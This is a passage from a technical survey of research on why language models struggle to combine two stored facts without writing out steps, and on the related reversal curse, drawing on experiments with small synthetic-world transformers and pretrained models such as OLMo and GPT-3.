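In a more targeted experiment, Ye and colleagues removed some of the exposed facts from the second-hop role only. A fact such as "Ben's friend is Dot" could still begin a chain, as in "Ben's friend's mentor", but no training question ended with it. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts second, while its performance on other questions did not change. Facts that came second more often in training also became usable in that position earlier. So to use a fact as the second hop, the model needed to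 see that same fact in that position during training.

Ye and colleagues trained one model only on two-hop examples, without the separate facts, and it still learned to answer new type II questions. Adding the separate facts made it learn sooner.

### Why the first hop is more forgiving

When a transformer processes "mentor" in the two-hop question "Fay mentor boss", its input so far is the same as in the one-hop question "Fay mentor", so its hidden state is the same too. Learning the one-hop fact therefore trains the state that the two-hop question starts from. If Ben is Fay's mentor, the second hop is the fact "Ben boss". Learning that fact doesn't train a shared state, because "Ben boss" and "Fay mentor boss" begin differently.

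This cannot be the whole explanation, since type OI succeeds so much later than type II. When the model could answer only type II questions, it could already recall the bridge from unexposed first facts but could not yet use it. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge from the hidden states of those facts 81% of the time with the logit lens, and 99% of the time when they let the rest of the model process the states first. With more training, the state for Ben reached through Fay became more like the states for Ben reached through Ada or Cal, and accuracy on OI questions rose as the states grew more similar.

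The effect depends on having many exposed facts to resemble. It appeared when 80% of the facts were exposed, but not at 50% or 30%. It also vanished when Ye and colleagues kept the two-hop examples but stopped training the model on the exposed facts individually. They therefore call the success on OI questions illusory. That seems too harsh, because the model does find the right answer through the right bridge, but the ability is clearly fragile.

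Phrasing may also matter. "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" start differently, so the first hop doesn't benefit from a shared beginning.

### Counting the bits

If a model has to store facts twice to compose them, it should run out of room sooner. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests this by measuring capacity, without looking at the model's layers. Suppose there are $N$ people and $R$ relations, and each relation links a person to another randomly chosen person. Picking out one person from $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a table of all the one-hop facts takes $NR\log_2 N$ bits. There are three obvious ways to answer two-hop questions, and each has a different cost. The figures below are for 1,000 people and 17 relations, ignoring the cost of learning the names:

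| Method | Bits | Example | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look facts up twice in one table | $NR\log_2 N$ | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| Use one table for each hop | $2NR\log_2 N$ | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| Memorise every two-hop answer | $NR^2\log_2 N$ | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

The last column relies on an earlier finding that a thoroughly trained transformer stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which makes it possible to test whether a model needs one table or two. A model with 1 million parameters should have room for about 2 million bits. It should be able to store that many bits' worth of one-hop facts if it needs one table, but start to fail at about 1 million if it needs two.

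The study used models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters, trained on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. When the models answered directly, the two-table method fitted the 2-bit limit far better than the alternatives. When they wrote out the bridge first, they stored more than two tables would have allowed and came close to the single-table figure. That makes sense, because a model can reuse the same table once it has written the bridge.

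The measurements match the formulas only roughly. In comparable runs on one-hop questions, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2. The curves for two-hop questions bend where they should be straight, and models with 12 layers gave less consistent results than those with 4. Classifiers trained to find the bridge in the hidden states did no better on models that composed than on models that had memorised. The capacity results favour double storage over the two alternatives in the table, but they don't establish it by themselves.

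The study's other test is easier to interpret. It taught the models every fact as a one-hop question, but left some facts out of all two-hop training questions, or out of just one of the two hops. Without a chain of thought, no model could use a fact in a hop where it had not appeared in training. With a chain of thought, the models always succeeded on facts that had not appeared as the second hop in training, as we would expect if they had learned those facts and only lacked a way to use them without writing out the steps.

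This result matches what Ye and colleagues found for the second hop but not for the first, which also needed exposure here. The difference may come from model size, though no experiment has settled this. These models were deliberately small for the amount they had to learn, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments unexposed first hops began to work only late in training and only when most facts were exposed.

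The number of relations also seems to matter. With $R$ relations, composing takes $R/2$ times less storage than memorising, a factor of 8.5 for 17 relations but only 2 for four. When the researchers cut the number of relations to four, the models memorised the two-hop answers, hardly learned the one-hop facts, and could not answer any new questions. The researchers attribute this to small models filling up with memorised answers early on, which leaves no room for the facts they would need for composition.

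### Early and late copies in a pretrained model

All of the models so far were small and knew nothing but random facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for the same division of labour in OLMo-7b, a 32-layer language model trained on ordinary text. They taught it new facts in two separate experiments:

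- For the first hop, they taught it where invented people live ("John Doe lives in Tokyo"), then tested whether it knew which language people speak in John Doe's city.
- For the second hop, they taught it the names of invented mayors ("The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe"), then asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensō-ji, a temple in Tokyo.

Each experiment used 20 names and 20 cities. Feng and colleagues ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the position of the right one. Zero means that it came first, and guessing would give 9.5 on average. They then repeated the fine-tuning with some of the layers frozen, so that the new fact could go only into the others:

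| Frozen layers | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Except in the bottom row, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly. Facts learned only in the last eight layers worked as second hops but poorly as first hops, and facts learned only in the first 24 layers showed the reverse. So a model can know a fact but fail to use it in one of the hops because the fact is in the wrong layers.

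Ordinary fine-tuning updates every layer, and Feng and colleagues found that it stores new facts throughout the model, though more heavily in the early and middle layers. They showed this by fine-tuning every layer and then restoring some to their original state. With the last eight layers restored, OLMo could still name the mayor of Tokyo (an average rank of 0.10), but not when the question described Tokyo by its temple (6.30).

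In OLMo, a fact taught only on its own reached the upper layers in a usable form, which never happened in the random worlds.

### Facts first, then their consequences

Feng and colleagues think a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. If a model has stored the city where a person lives and is then trained on a sentence about which language that person's neighbours speak, it can memorise the sentence or learn to derive the language from the city. If the sentence about the neighbours comes first, the model has no stored city to use and can only memorise the sentence.

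To test this, Feng and colleagues made up a new kind of consequence. They assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug", so that anyone who daxes Tokyo also wugs the tiger. They trained OLMo on the dax facts and wug consequences for 80 people, with the facts first, the consequences first, or both mixed together. They then trained it on only the dax facts for 20 new people and tested whether it could name the animal each person wugs.

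The model did much better when it was trained on the facts first, or on facts and consequences mixed together, than when it was trained on the consequences first. Yet it had learned the original 80 people's facts and consequences equally well in all three cases. Some ability remained even with the consequences first, and in some runs of other models the order made little difference. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of another mechanism, which they have not identified.

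No sentence in this experiment states that Tokyo goes with the tiger. That link appears only through particular people, always as a second hop. The new people's dax facts have no compositional exposure, so the test questions are of type OI. A language model with 7 billion parameters answers them after seeing each city's animal in connection with about four people.

Feng and colleagues also moved the new ability between models. They added the weight change from learning the consequences to a copy of OLMo that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, they added the weight change from a model that had learned the consequences without learning the facts, and the rank improved only to 8.38. The first weight change must therefore contain something like a general mapping from city to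 animal. It also contains some memorisation, because the copy still gave some preference to the original animals.

### Does exposure explain the Scala result?

These experiments suggest why a model could sometimes name the creator of Nadia's favourite programming language, Scala, but not the birthplace of Russ's spouse, a question that Balesni and colleagues left open.

In the experiment with Russ, every test question was of type OO, because all the two-hop training examples were about other couples. This was unavoidable because the only fact that leads to Hay is the marriage to Russ, so the only question that uses Hay's birthplace as a second hop is the test question itself. Given the results from the random worlds, one would expect chance-level accuracy.

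The question about Nadia looks like type OI. Her favourite language is a new fact with no exposure, but the link from Scala to Martin Odersky has probably served as a second hop in the pretraining data, for instance in a text about the creator of the language used to write Apache Spark, a data-processing system. Ye and colleagues found that models can answer questions of this type. The low accuracy would also be unsurprising, because many of the facts in the test are obscure and may rarely or never have served as a second hop in the pretraining data.

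This is still an inference, because none of these studies counted how often a natural fact appears as a second hop in pretraining data. Researchers could count this for OLMo, whose training data is public.

The inference also implies that the model should fail in the reverse case, a type IO question with a natural first hop and a synthetic second hop. The experiment with the mayors had this setup, but OLMo mostly succeeded. It had never seen the new mayor in a two-hop example, yet it ranked the right name on average within the top three of 20, and higher still when the early layers were frozen.

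A good average rank does not mean that the model answers correctly, and the effect appeared only at some learning rates. It was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, although the ranks improved in those models too. Balesni and colleagues also advise caution because all the questions were about people and cities. Even so, this pretrained model is an exception to the strict rule from the random worlds that a fact must itself have appeared as a second hop.

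A looser rule might explain the difference between Tokyo and Hay. Tokyo has been the bridge in many sentences, so OLMo's late layers may already be able to look up facts about a city that the text describes but doesn't name, and fine-tuning may add one more fact there. Hay had not been a bridge before. But this can't be the full answer, because Ben and his equivalents in the random worlds had served as bridges many times, and the model still failed when the second hop was an unexposed fact about them.

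Timing might explain the difference. The models in the random worlds memorised every one-hop fact near the start, before they had built a second lookup in their upper layers. Once a model predicts a fact perfectly, further training on it changes very little, so the fact stays where it is. OLMo, by contrast, learned its new mayors after pretraining had built whatever it uses for second hops. This is speculation, but one could test it by teaching a model in a random world new facts after it has learned to compose.

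A model can fail to combine two facts even when the second has often appeared as a second hop in training. Shi taught a model a new country of citizenship for a person named Lena Hart. The model could state the new country, but it answered every two-hop question about her, such as who her country's head of state is, as if she were still a citizen of the old one. Countries' leaders surely appear as second hops very often in training, but fine-tuning had stored Lena Hart's new citizenship in layers close to the output, too late for the second hop to use it. Unlike with Lena Hart, the model had no earlier answer about Nadia that could interfere.

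A rival explanation is that natural facts are easier to build on because of how the model represents them. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave an arbitrary label to each answer to a familiar question, such as which continent a place is in. Every place in Europe might get the label "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on the labels of some places, including Paris, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave the same label to Munich. To do so, a model has to use a stored fact without being asked to state it. This differs from the usual two-hop question because the model never learns "Europe is crab" as a fact.

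Across 11 models and 70 relations, success depended heavily on how well a linear classifier could predict the original answer ("Europe") from the model's hidden state for the place. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the places appear in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Some facts that the models recalled well were almost useless for learning anything new.

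The model may therefore be able to use Scala's creator as a second hop because it represents Scala in an easily readable way, regardless of which questions appeared in its pretraining data. Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often a subject appears, but not for how often its facts appear in combination with others. Frequent combination with other facts might itself make a fact easily readable, in which case the two explanations would describe the same process.

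## The bridge entity as an output and as an input

A model may fail even when the second fact is stored in the right layers, because the bridge entity reaches those layers in a form they cannot use. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this happens with Russ and Hay. When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it has to produce the word "Hay", so training shapes a hidden state that makes "Hay" the likely next word. When it trains on "Hay was born in Showing", it reads the word "Hay", and the birthplace becomes attached to the hidden state that forms on reading it. To say directly where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to retrieve the birthplace using the first state, but it has only learned to do so using the second. Training on the facts separately does not require the two states to match.

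Even a single token has two vectors in most current language models. One is the embedding, which the model uses when it reads the token, and the other helps determine how likely the model is to write it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that when developers add a new token to a model's vocabulary, the model needs dedicated training data to connect the two. (They suspect that a similar split lies behind the reversal curse.)

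The hypothesis explains why written steps help, since the model produces "Hay" as an output and then reads it as an input. It could also explain why storing the facts in the right order of layers did not help, since that did not change the form in which the bridge arrived. But Balesni and colleagues already had these results when they proposed the hypothesis, so it needs other tests.

### Rewarding a model for forming the bridge

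Ordinary training rewards a right answer whether the model composed two facts or memorised the result. Balesni and colleagues therefore added a second loss that rewarded Llama 3 8B for representing the bridge on the way to the answer:

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+c\,L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $c$ sets the weight of the extra one. They applied $L_{\text{aux}}$ to a single hidden state, the output of layer 10 of 32 at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". They tried two versions:

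- The logit-lens version penalises the state if the logit lens gives "Hay" a low probability. In effect, it asks for the bridge as an output.
- The embedding version penalises the state for pointing in a different direction from the embedding of "Hay". It asks for the bridge as an input.

Both extra losses reached zero on the training couples but stayed close to chance on new ones. For new couples, the logit-lens loss was around 10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right bridge. The cosine similarity with the right embedding was around 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct answers to new two-hop questions also stayed at chance.

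So the experiment never gave the second hop a well-formed bridge. The model had probably memorised what to put in layer 10 for each of the 450 training couples. For a new couple, that layer held almost no sign of the right person, although the model could name the spouse when asked. This is good evidence that such supervision does not carry over from one bridge to another, but weak evidence about whether Llama could have used the bridge if it had been there.

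The extra loss also rewarded only the first hop. A model could place "Hay" in layer 10 without using it and still produce the training answer from memory. Balesni and colleagues suggest also rewarding the bridge for its effect on the final answer. That would require second-order gradients (derivatives of derivatives), which are difficult to implement when training is spread across many machines.

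### What the upper layers learn from a one-hop fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces the bridge entity through an eight-layer transformer that the researchers trained on a random world the same size as the one Wang and colleagues used. By layer 5, the model has computed the bridge entity. The researchers wanted to know whether the model forms the same state for an entity regardless of which fact leads to it.

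To find out, they took a two-hop question from the training set, such as "Cal mentor rival", and replaced the layer-5 state at "mentor" with the one from "Ada mentor". Both states stand for Ben, so the answer should still be Eve if the later layers treat them as equivalent. (The model might already have worked out Eve at "rival", so the researchers also replaced the state there with one from a question that had a different answer.)

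Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. It began to work with states from exposed facts around when the model began to answer new questions made from such facts. It later began to work with states from unexposed facts such as "Fay mentor", as the model learned to use those as first hops too. Ye and colleagues had seen these states grow more alike, and the swap confirms that they become interchangeable for the rest of the model, so the first hop seems to work properly.

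The upper layers are a different matter. For the one-hop question "Ben boss", the lower layers do the lookup, and by layer 5 the state at "boss" already stands for Gus. To see how much work remains after that, the researchers looked for a single matrix $W$ that predicts the final state from the layer-5 state:

$$h^{(8)}\approx W h^{(5)}.$$

This worked almost perfectly on one-hop questions they had not used to fit the matrix, but much less well on two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine Ben with the second relation.

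Blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 led to the same conclusion. On one-hop questions, stopping the relation from attending to the entity made little difference. On two-hop questions, stopping the second relation from attending to the first reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Learning that Ben's boss is Gus therefore teaches the upper layers to turn a state for Gus into the word "Gus", but not to get from Ben to Gus. That explains why the model fails on "Ada mentor boss". So far, though, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the missing second copy that Wang and colleagues described. If the upper layers never learned who Ben's boss is, they cannot supply the answer, however Ben is represented.

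The researchers then taught layers 6 to 8 the unexposed facts directly. They collected the layer-5 states for each entity and each relation from two-hop training questions. They fed pairs of these states, such as those for Ben and "boss", into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to answer "Gus". They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its other abilities.

The extra stage took 7,750 steps, after 3.5 million steps of ordinary training. It substantially raised accuracy on two-hop questions with an unexposed second fact, without showing the model any such question. But it gave the upper layers the missing fact in the form they would later receive it, so the result does not separate the effect of the fact from the effect of its form.

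Another experiment comes closer to separating them. The researchers taught one-hop facts to the upper four layers using token embeddings, the form in which a model reads an entity. In an ordinarily trained model, a bridge looks very different from the same entity when the model reads it. The cosine similarity between the bridge's state after layer 5 and the state that layer 1 forms on reading the entity was −0.003, so the two had essentially nothing in common. These are the accuracies on three types of question:

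| Training | Ada's mentor's boss (second fact unexposed) | Fay's mentor's friend (first fact unexposed) | Fay's mentor's boss (both unexposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost 0% | Over 80% | Almost 0% |
| Ordinary, plus all facts taught to the upper half as embeddings | Almost 100% | About 6% | About 4% |
| All facts taught to each half separately as embeddings, plus two-hop examples | High | 25% | 15% |

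After the extra training on embeddings, the model can use the fact about Ben's boss when it reaches Ben through Ada, but almost never when it reaches him through Fay. Where the fact is stored can't explain the difference, because both questions need the same fact in the same layers. If the model still recalls Ben as Fay's mentor, the likely reason is that it represents Ben differently in the two cases. Training on two-hop questions that go through Ada can push its representation of Ben towards the embedding that works as input to the upper layers, but none of the two-hop training questions go through Fay.

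The researchers attribute the poor results for Fay to interference, because the model learns each fact in two different ways. They tried to avoid this by teaching the two halves separately, which helped somewhat. The two explanations may be compatible, since interference could keep the states reached through Fay from taking the right form.

### Teaching a model to repeat the bridge

In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu proposed a simple remedy: add training examples in which the model reads a bridge entity and has to repeat it. They call this a zero-hop task because it requires no facts. "Hay" is now both an input and an output in the same example.

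In the symbolic tests, the models trained only on one-hop facts and these repetitions, with no two-hop questions. In the simplest version, which had one relation for each hop, small models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly every two-hop question correctly. GPT-2-style models trained without the repetitions failed, even though they used a single table of vectors for both reading and writing tokens, so sharing the table does not solve the problem by itself.

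The revised version of the paper, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, proves why the repetitions work in a much simpler model. In this model, each token has a fixed row of scores, one for every possible answer. The model adds up the rows for the tokens in a question and picks the answer with the highest total. The proof includes a set of scores that satisfies all the training examples. Here it is with the names from the Russ and Hay experiment, leaving out terms that become negligible when there are many couples:

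| Token | Hay | Other spouses | Showing | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Russ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "spouse" | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "birthplace" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Russ + "spouse" + "birthplace"** | 0.5 | −0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |

No training example requires Russ's row to favour Showing over other cities. The 0.5 arises because it makes Russ's row exactly half of Hay's. Gradient descent on this kind of model tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when rows are multiples of one another. With the scores above, each couple adds about 2.5 to the norm. Changing Russ's 0.5 to zero would raise each couple's contribution to about 2.83, so training slightly favours linking Russ to Showing.

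Without the repetitions, Hay's row does not need a high score for "Hay", so it does not have to resemble Russ's row, and the model saves nothing by linking Russ to Showing. The proof shows that "Hay" then scores higher than "Showing" on the two-hop question, so the model answers incorrectly.

This is an odd kind of composition, because the model would also answer "Showing" if someone asked where Russ was born. When the question contains only "Russ" and "birthplace", Showing scores 1.5 and every other city scores 1. Lin and colleagues call the solution a shortcut from the subject to the answer.

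Such a shortcut should fail when there are several possible first relations. Suppose the model also knows Russ's teacher and doctor. Russ's row then points to three birthplaces, and adding up rows gives the model no good way to choose the right one. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily in both the simple model and ordinary transformers.

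Starting training with smaller weights or penalising large weights more strongly recovered much of the lost accuracy. In models trained this way, the state after "Russ spouse" moved close to the state for "Hay", as one would expect if the model had learned to treat the two forms as the same person. This did not happen in standard GPT-2 models.

The repetitions also help only with the entities the model has repeated. When Lin and colleagues removed or corrupted some of the repetitions, accuracy closely followed the share left intact. The model had not learned a general rule that a name refers to the same thing whether the model writes it or reads it.

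Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved a similar result for a simplified transformer with trainable attention. The model makes no errors if it is trained on the repetitions, but does no better than guessing if it isn't. In their experiments, GPT-2 scored 99.7% with the repetitions and 0% without them. The cosine similarity between its final states for the subject and the bridge was 0.96 with the repetitions and 0.02 without them.

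But the test question in that study leaves out the first relation. The prompt contains the equivalent of "Russ" and "birthplace", and "Showing" counts as the right answer. This tests the shortcut directly, so the 99.7% is weak evidence that the model can follow a chain of two relations.

#### Repetition in pretrained models

Lin and colleagues also looked for this shortcut in eight pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on one-hop facts about real novels, their authors and the authors' birthplaces, then tested them with prompts that left out the author, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". Where fine-tuning had taught a model to answer the full two-hop question, it had also made the author's birthplace clearly more likely after this prompt. Where the model still failed, fine-tuning had made the birthplace only slightly more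 likely.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence of a direct link between the novel and the city. However, novels are not born anywhere, so a model might interpret the prompt as being about the author and then combine the two facts. The shortened "Imagine" prompts had the same weakness.

According to the first version of the paper, adding the repetitions to the fine-tuning of pretrained models did not significantly improve accuracy. The revised version omits this remark. The repetitions may have helped little because models already learn to repeat names during pretraining. Lin and colleagues found that successive versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining repeated bridge entities with consistently high accuracy.

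The experiment with Russ and Hay raises a further doubt. In the training examples that Balesni and colleagues show, the answer to the question about Hay's birthplace is a full sentence, "Hay was born in Showing," so the model reads "Hay" in the question and has to write it in the answer. This resembles the zero-hop task and also covers the bridges in the test questions, yet direct accuracy stayed at chance. A large model can probably use attention to copy a name from the prompt without changing how it looks up facts about that person. If so, being able to repeat "Hay" would not make Hay usable as a bridge.

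### Is the bridge late or unusable?

For a bridge entity such as the one in Yu and colleagues' Mozart example, the only problem may be that it appears in too late a layer. Moving the model's own hidden state for the entity to a layer below the second fact should then produce the right answer, but it should not help if the state has the wrong form.

Lin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-2-style models. They gave a model the equivalent of "Russ spouse", saved the state at "spouse" from different layers, and put it in place of "Hay" in "Hay birthplace". Without the zero-hop task, the model completely failed to answer OOD questions. Lateness cannot explain the failure when they inserted the state below the layers where the model looks up Hay's birthplace.

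Looped transformers support the same conclusion. They run the same layers twice, so the second fact is still available after the bridge entity appears. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a looped transformer still answered only 8.3% of out-of-distribution two-hop questions correctly. When they mixed the bridge entity's state with its token embedding, the model answered nearly all of them.

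Both of these results come from small models trained on symbols. In pretrained language models, Biran and colleagues repaired many failures by back-patching, which moves states unchanged to lower layers. Some of those repairs may be luck, but a state in an entirely unusable form should rarely lead to the right answer. A model trained on ordinary text also has to predict most names and then read them, which may make the two forms more similar than they are in models trained on symbols.

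Timing matters in pretrained models even when the form of the bridge is good, because the states Shi inserted had the form a model gets from reading and still helped only in early layers. To measure how much the form matters, one could take the questions a model fails and insert two versions of the bridge at the same early layer: the state the model computed itself and the state it forms when it reads the name. If both versions repaired the same number of failures, lateness would be enough to explain them. If the state from reading repaired many more, the form of the bridge would also be part of the problem.

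## Reversal and comparison: other limits on using stored facts

A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce "Hay" after reading "Russ". To name Hay's spouse, it would have to produce "Russ" after reading "Hay", and a model trained on the fact in only one order usually can't. This failure is called the reversal curse. It involves one fact and no bridge entity, so a missing second hop can't explain it. Models also have trouble comparing two stored facts, or sorting one into a category, without writing anything first.

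### One fact in two directions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each statement came in 30 phrasings. The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wording. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters:

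| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.)

A model that scored zero could still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. They gave the models a description and checked whether the correct name was more likely than a random name from the training data. Across 12 runs covering four model sizes, they found no significant difference, and in 11 of the runs the random name was slightly more likely on average. This is the same kind of control as the shuffled answers in the Russ and Hay experiment, and Balesni, Korbak and Evans worked on both papers.

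Training on more people, using more phrasings or changing the fine-tuning method did not help. But when the statement was in the prompt, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters could reverse it almost every time.

The failure is milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the parents, even with ten attempts each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. The likely reason is that most texts mention the famous person first, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may explain some of the missing answers, but Llama models without such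 training had the same difficulty.

### Why learning one order leaves the other alone

Let $A$ be the name and $B$ the description. When a model trains on "A is B", it predicts each word from the words before it, so training raises

$$\log p(A)+\log p(B\mid A).$$

The reverse question needs $p(A\mid B)$. Bayes's rule connects the two:

$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(B\mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

A system that applied this rule to what it had learned would get the reverse without having to learn it separately. A language model instead computes $p(A\mid B)$ in a separate forward pass that starts from the description, using whatever its weights associate with those words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence in the forward order does not directly reinforce the reverse prediction. The model does read the description during training,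 but the name came earlier in the sentence, and the loss depends only on the words still to come.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that a weight update on the sentence about Daphne Barrington may add information about her film to the state that forms when the model reads her name. But nothing makes the same update add her name to the state that forms when the model reads about the film. *DiffER* (2026) makes a similar point about the MLPs, which work as one-way memories in which a pattern retrieves the information stored with it, but not the reverse.

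*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. After training only on forward facts, the model gives the correct name exactly the same score as every other candidate on the reverse question. GPT-3's failure to favor the right name over a random one looks like the same effect in a much larger model.

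### Teaching a model to reverse facts

One remedy is to show the model both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact. Changing what the model has to predict also works. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero.

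Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that a model trained to fill gaps stores a fact once, in a form it can use in either direction. They trained BERT-Large, which can read the text on both sides of a gap, and Gemma 3 4B, which was given a copy of each sentence with a gap before it had to write the sentence in full. BERT-Large correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 45.0%. But accuracy dropped to zero when the gap never fell on the entity that the reversed question asks for, so the models had to be trained to produce that entity from the rest of the sentence.

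Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably tell whether a step between states led from a fact to its reverse or to a different fact. For Gemma, this was true even when the other fact was entirely unrelated. The simplest reading is that the models learned two separate entries for one fact, though a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible. Composition similarly requires a standard transformer to have a second copy of a fact in its upper layers.

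Ma and colleagues tried to avoid training on the reverse order at all. They adapted the repetitions that Lin and colleagues had used for two-hop questions and fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did nothing for reversal. These three statements worked better (in the training data they were questions and answers):

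- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (The researchers included this six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model has now learned a name and a wife for "Alice's husband", and the same name for "Bob". If it treats the two phrases as referring to the same person, it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice. It named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, compared with 0% when trained on the forward facts alone.

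The method is sensitive to the length of the names and the penalty for large weights. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose from 12% to 55% and then fell. The model also sometimes answered that Bob's wife is Bob, apparently because it had learned from the second statement to repeat the name it had just read.

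The most informative experiment on the cause is probably one by Wang and Sun, who represented each entity by a single learned vector instead of a name. They trained ordinary transformers on both directions of the facts about some entities, but on only one direction of each fact about the others. The models learned to infer the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always comes first. When Wang and Sun replaced each vector with a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to exactly zero, whatever the depth of the model.

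They blame two things. One is the mismatch between an entity as the model reads it and as the model predicts it, which may also hinder the second hop. The other is interference between entities with overlapping names. Suppose an MLP layer forms the vectors $a$ and $b$ for two people, using internal activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the model trains on both at once with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, the vector for the first person changes by

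$$\Delta a=-\eta\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is what the model should learn about $a$. The second comes from learning about $b$ and grows with the overlap $\alpha^\top\beta$, which will tend to be larger for Mary Stone and Mary Smith than for two people with nothing in common.

To fix the mismatch, Wang and Sun had the model predict the internal vector it would form on reading the second entity, instead of predicting its name. Reversal then began to work, but less well in deeper models and when more people shared a name. A special memory layer that keeps entities apart improved the results considerably. It did not help a model that still predicted names, so the mismatch seems to be the more basic problem. Neither change is ready for ordinary language models, because the researchers had to know in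 advance where the model represents each entity, and the memory layer assumes that every entity has exactly one name, shared with no other entity.

### Questions about stored biographies

Reversal questions ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which the model learned it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), an earlier instalment of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li also tested questions that keep the original direction but require more than repeating a stored fact. They trained small transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and tested them on others, who appeared in the training biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

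Simple retrieval worked if the biographies were varied enough. With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of such questions correctly. With five, in different wording and with the sentences shuffled, they answered more than 96.6% correctly. Even then, a model that could give Anya Briar Forger's full birth date, October 2, 1996, might fail to give the year alone, because it had only produced "1996" after the month and the day. Similarly, if the biographies always named a person's employer before the employer's location, the models could give the two in that order but often failed in the opposite order.

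For classification and comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li used birth months and majors. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score, such as 28 for communications and 99 for music. In one condition the models answered directly, and in another they learned to write the relevant month or major first. After fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people, they scored as follows:

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Month or major written first |
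|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person's birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the major's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between two majors' scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

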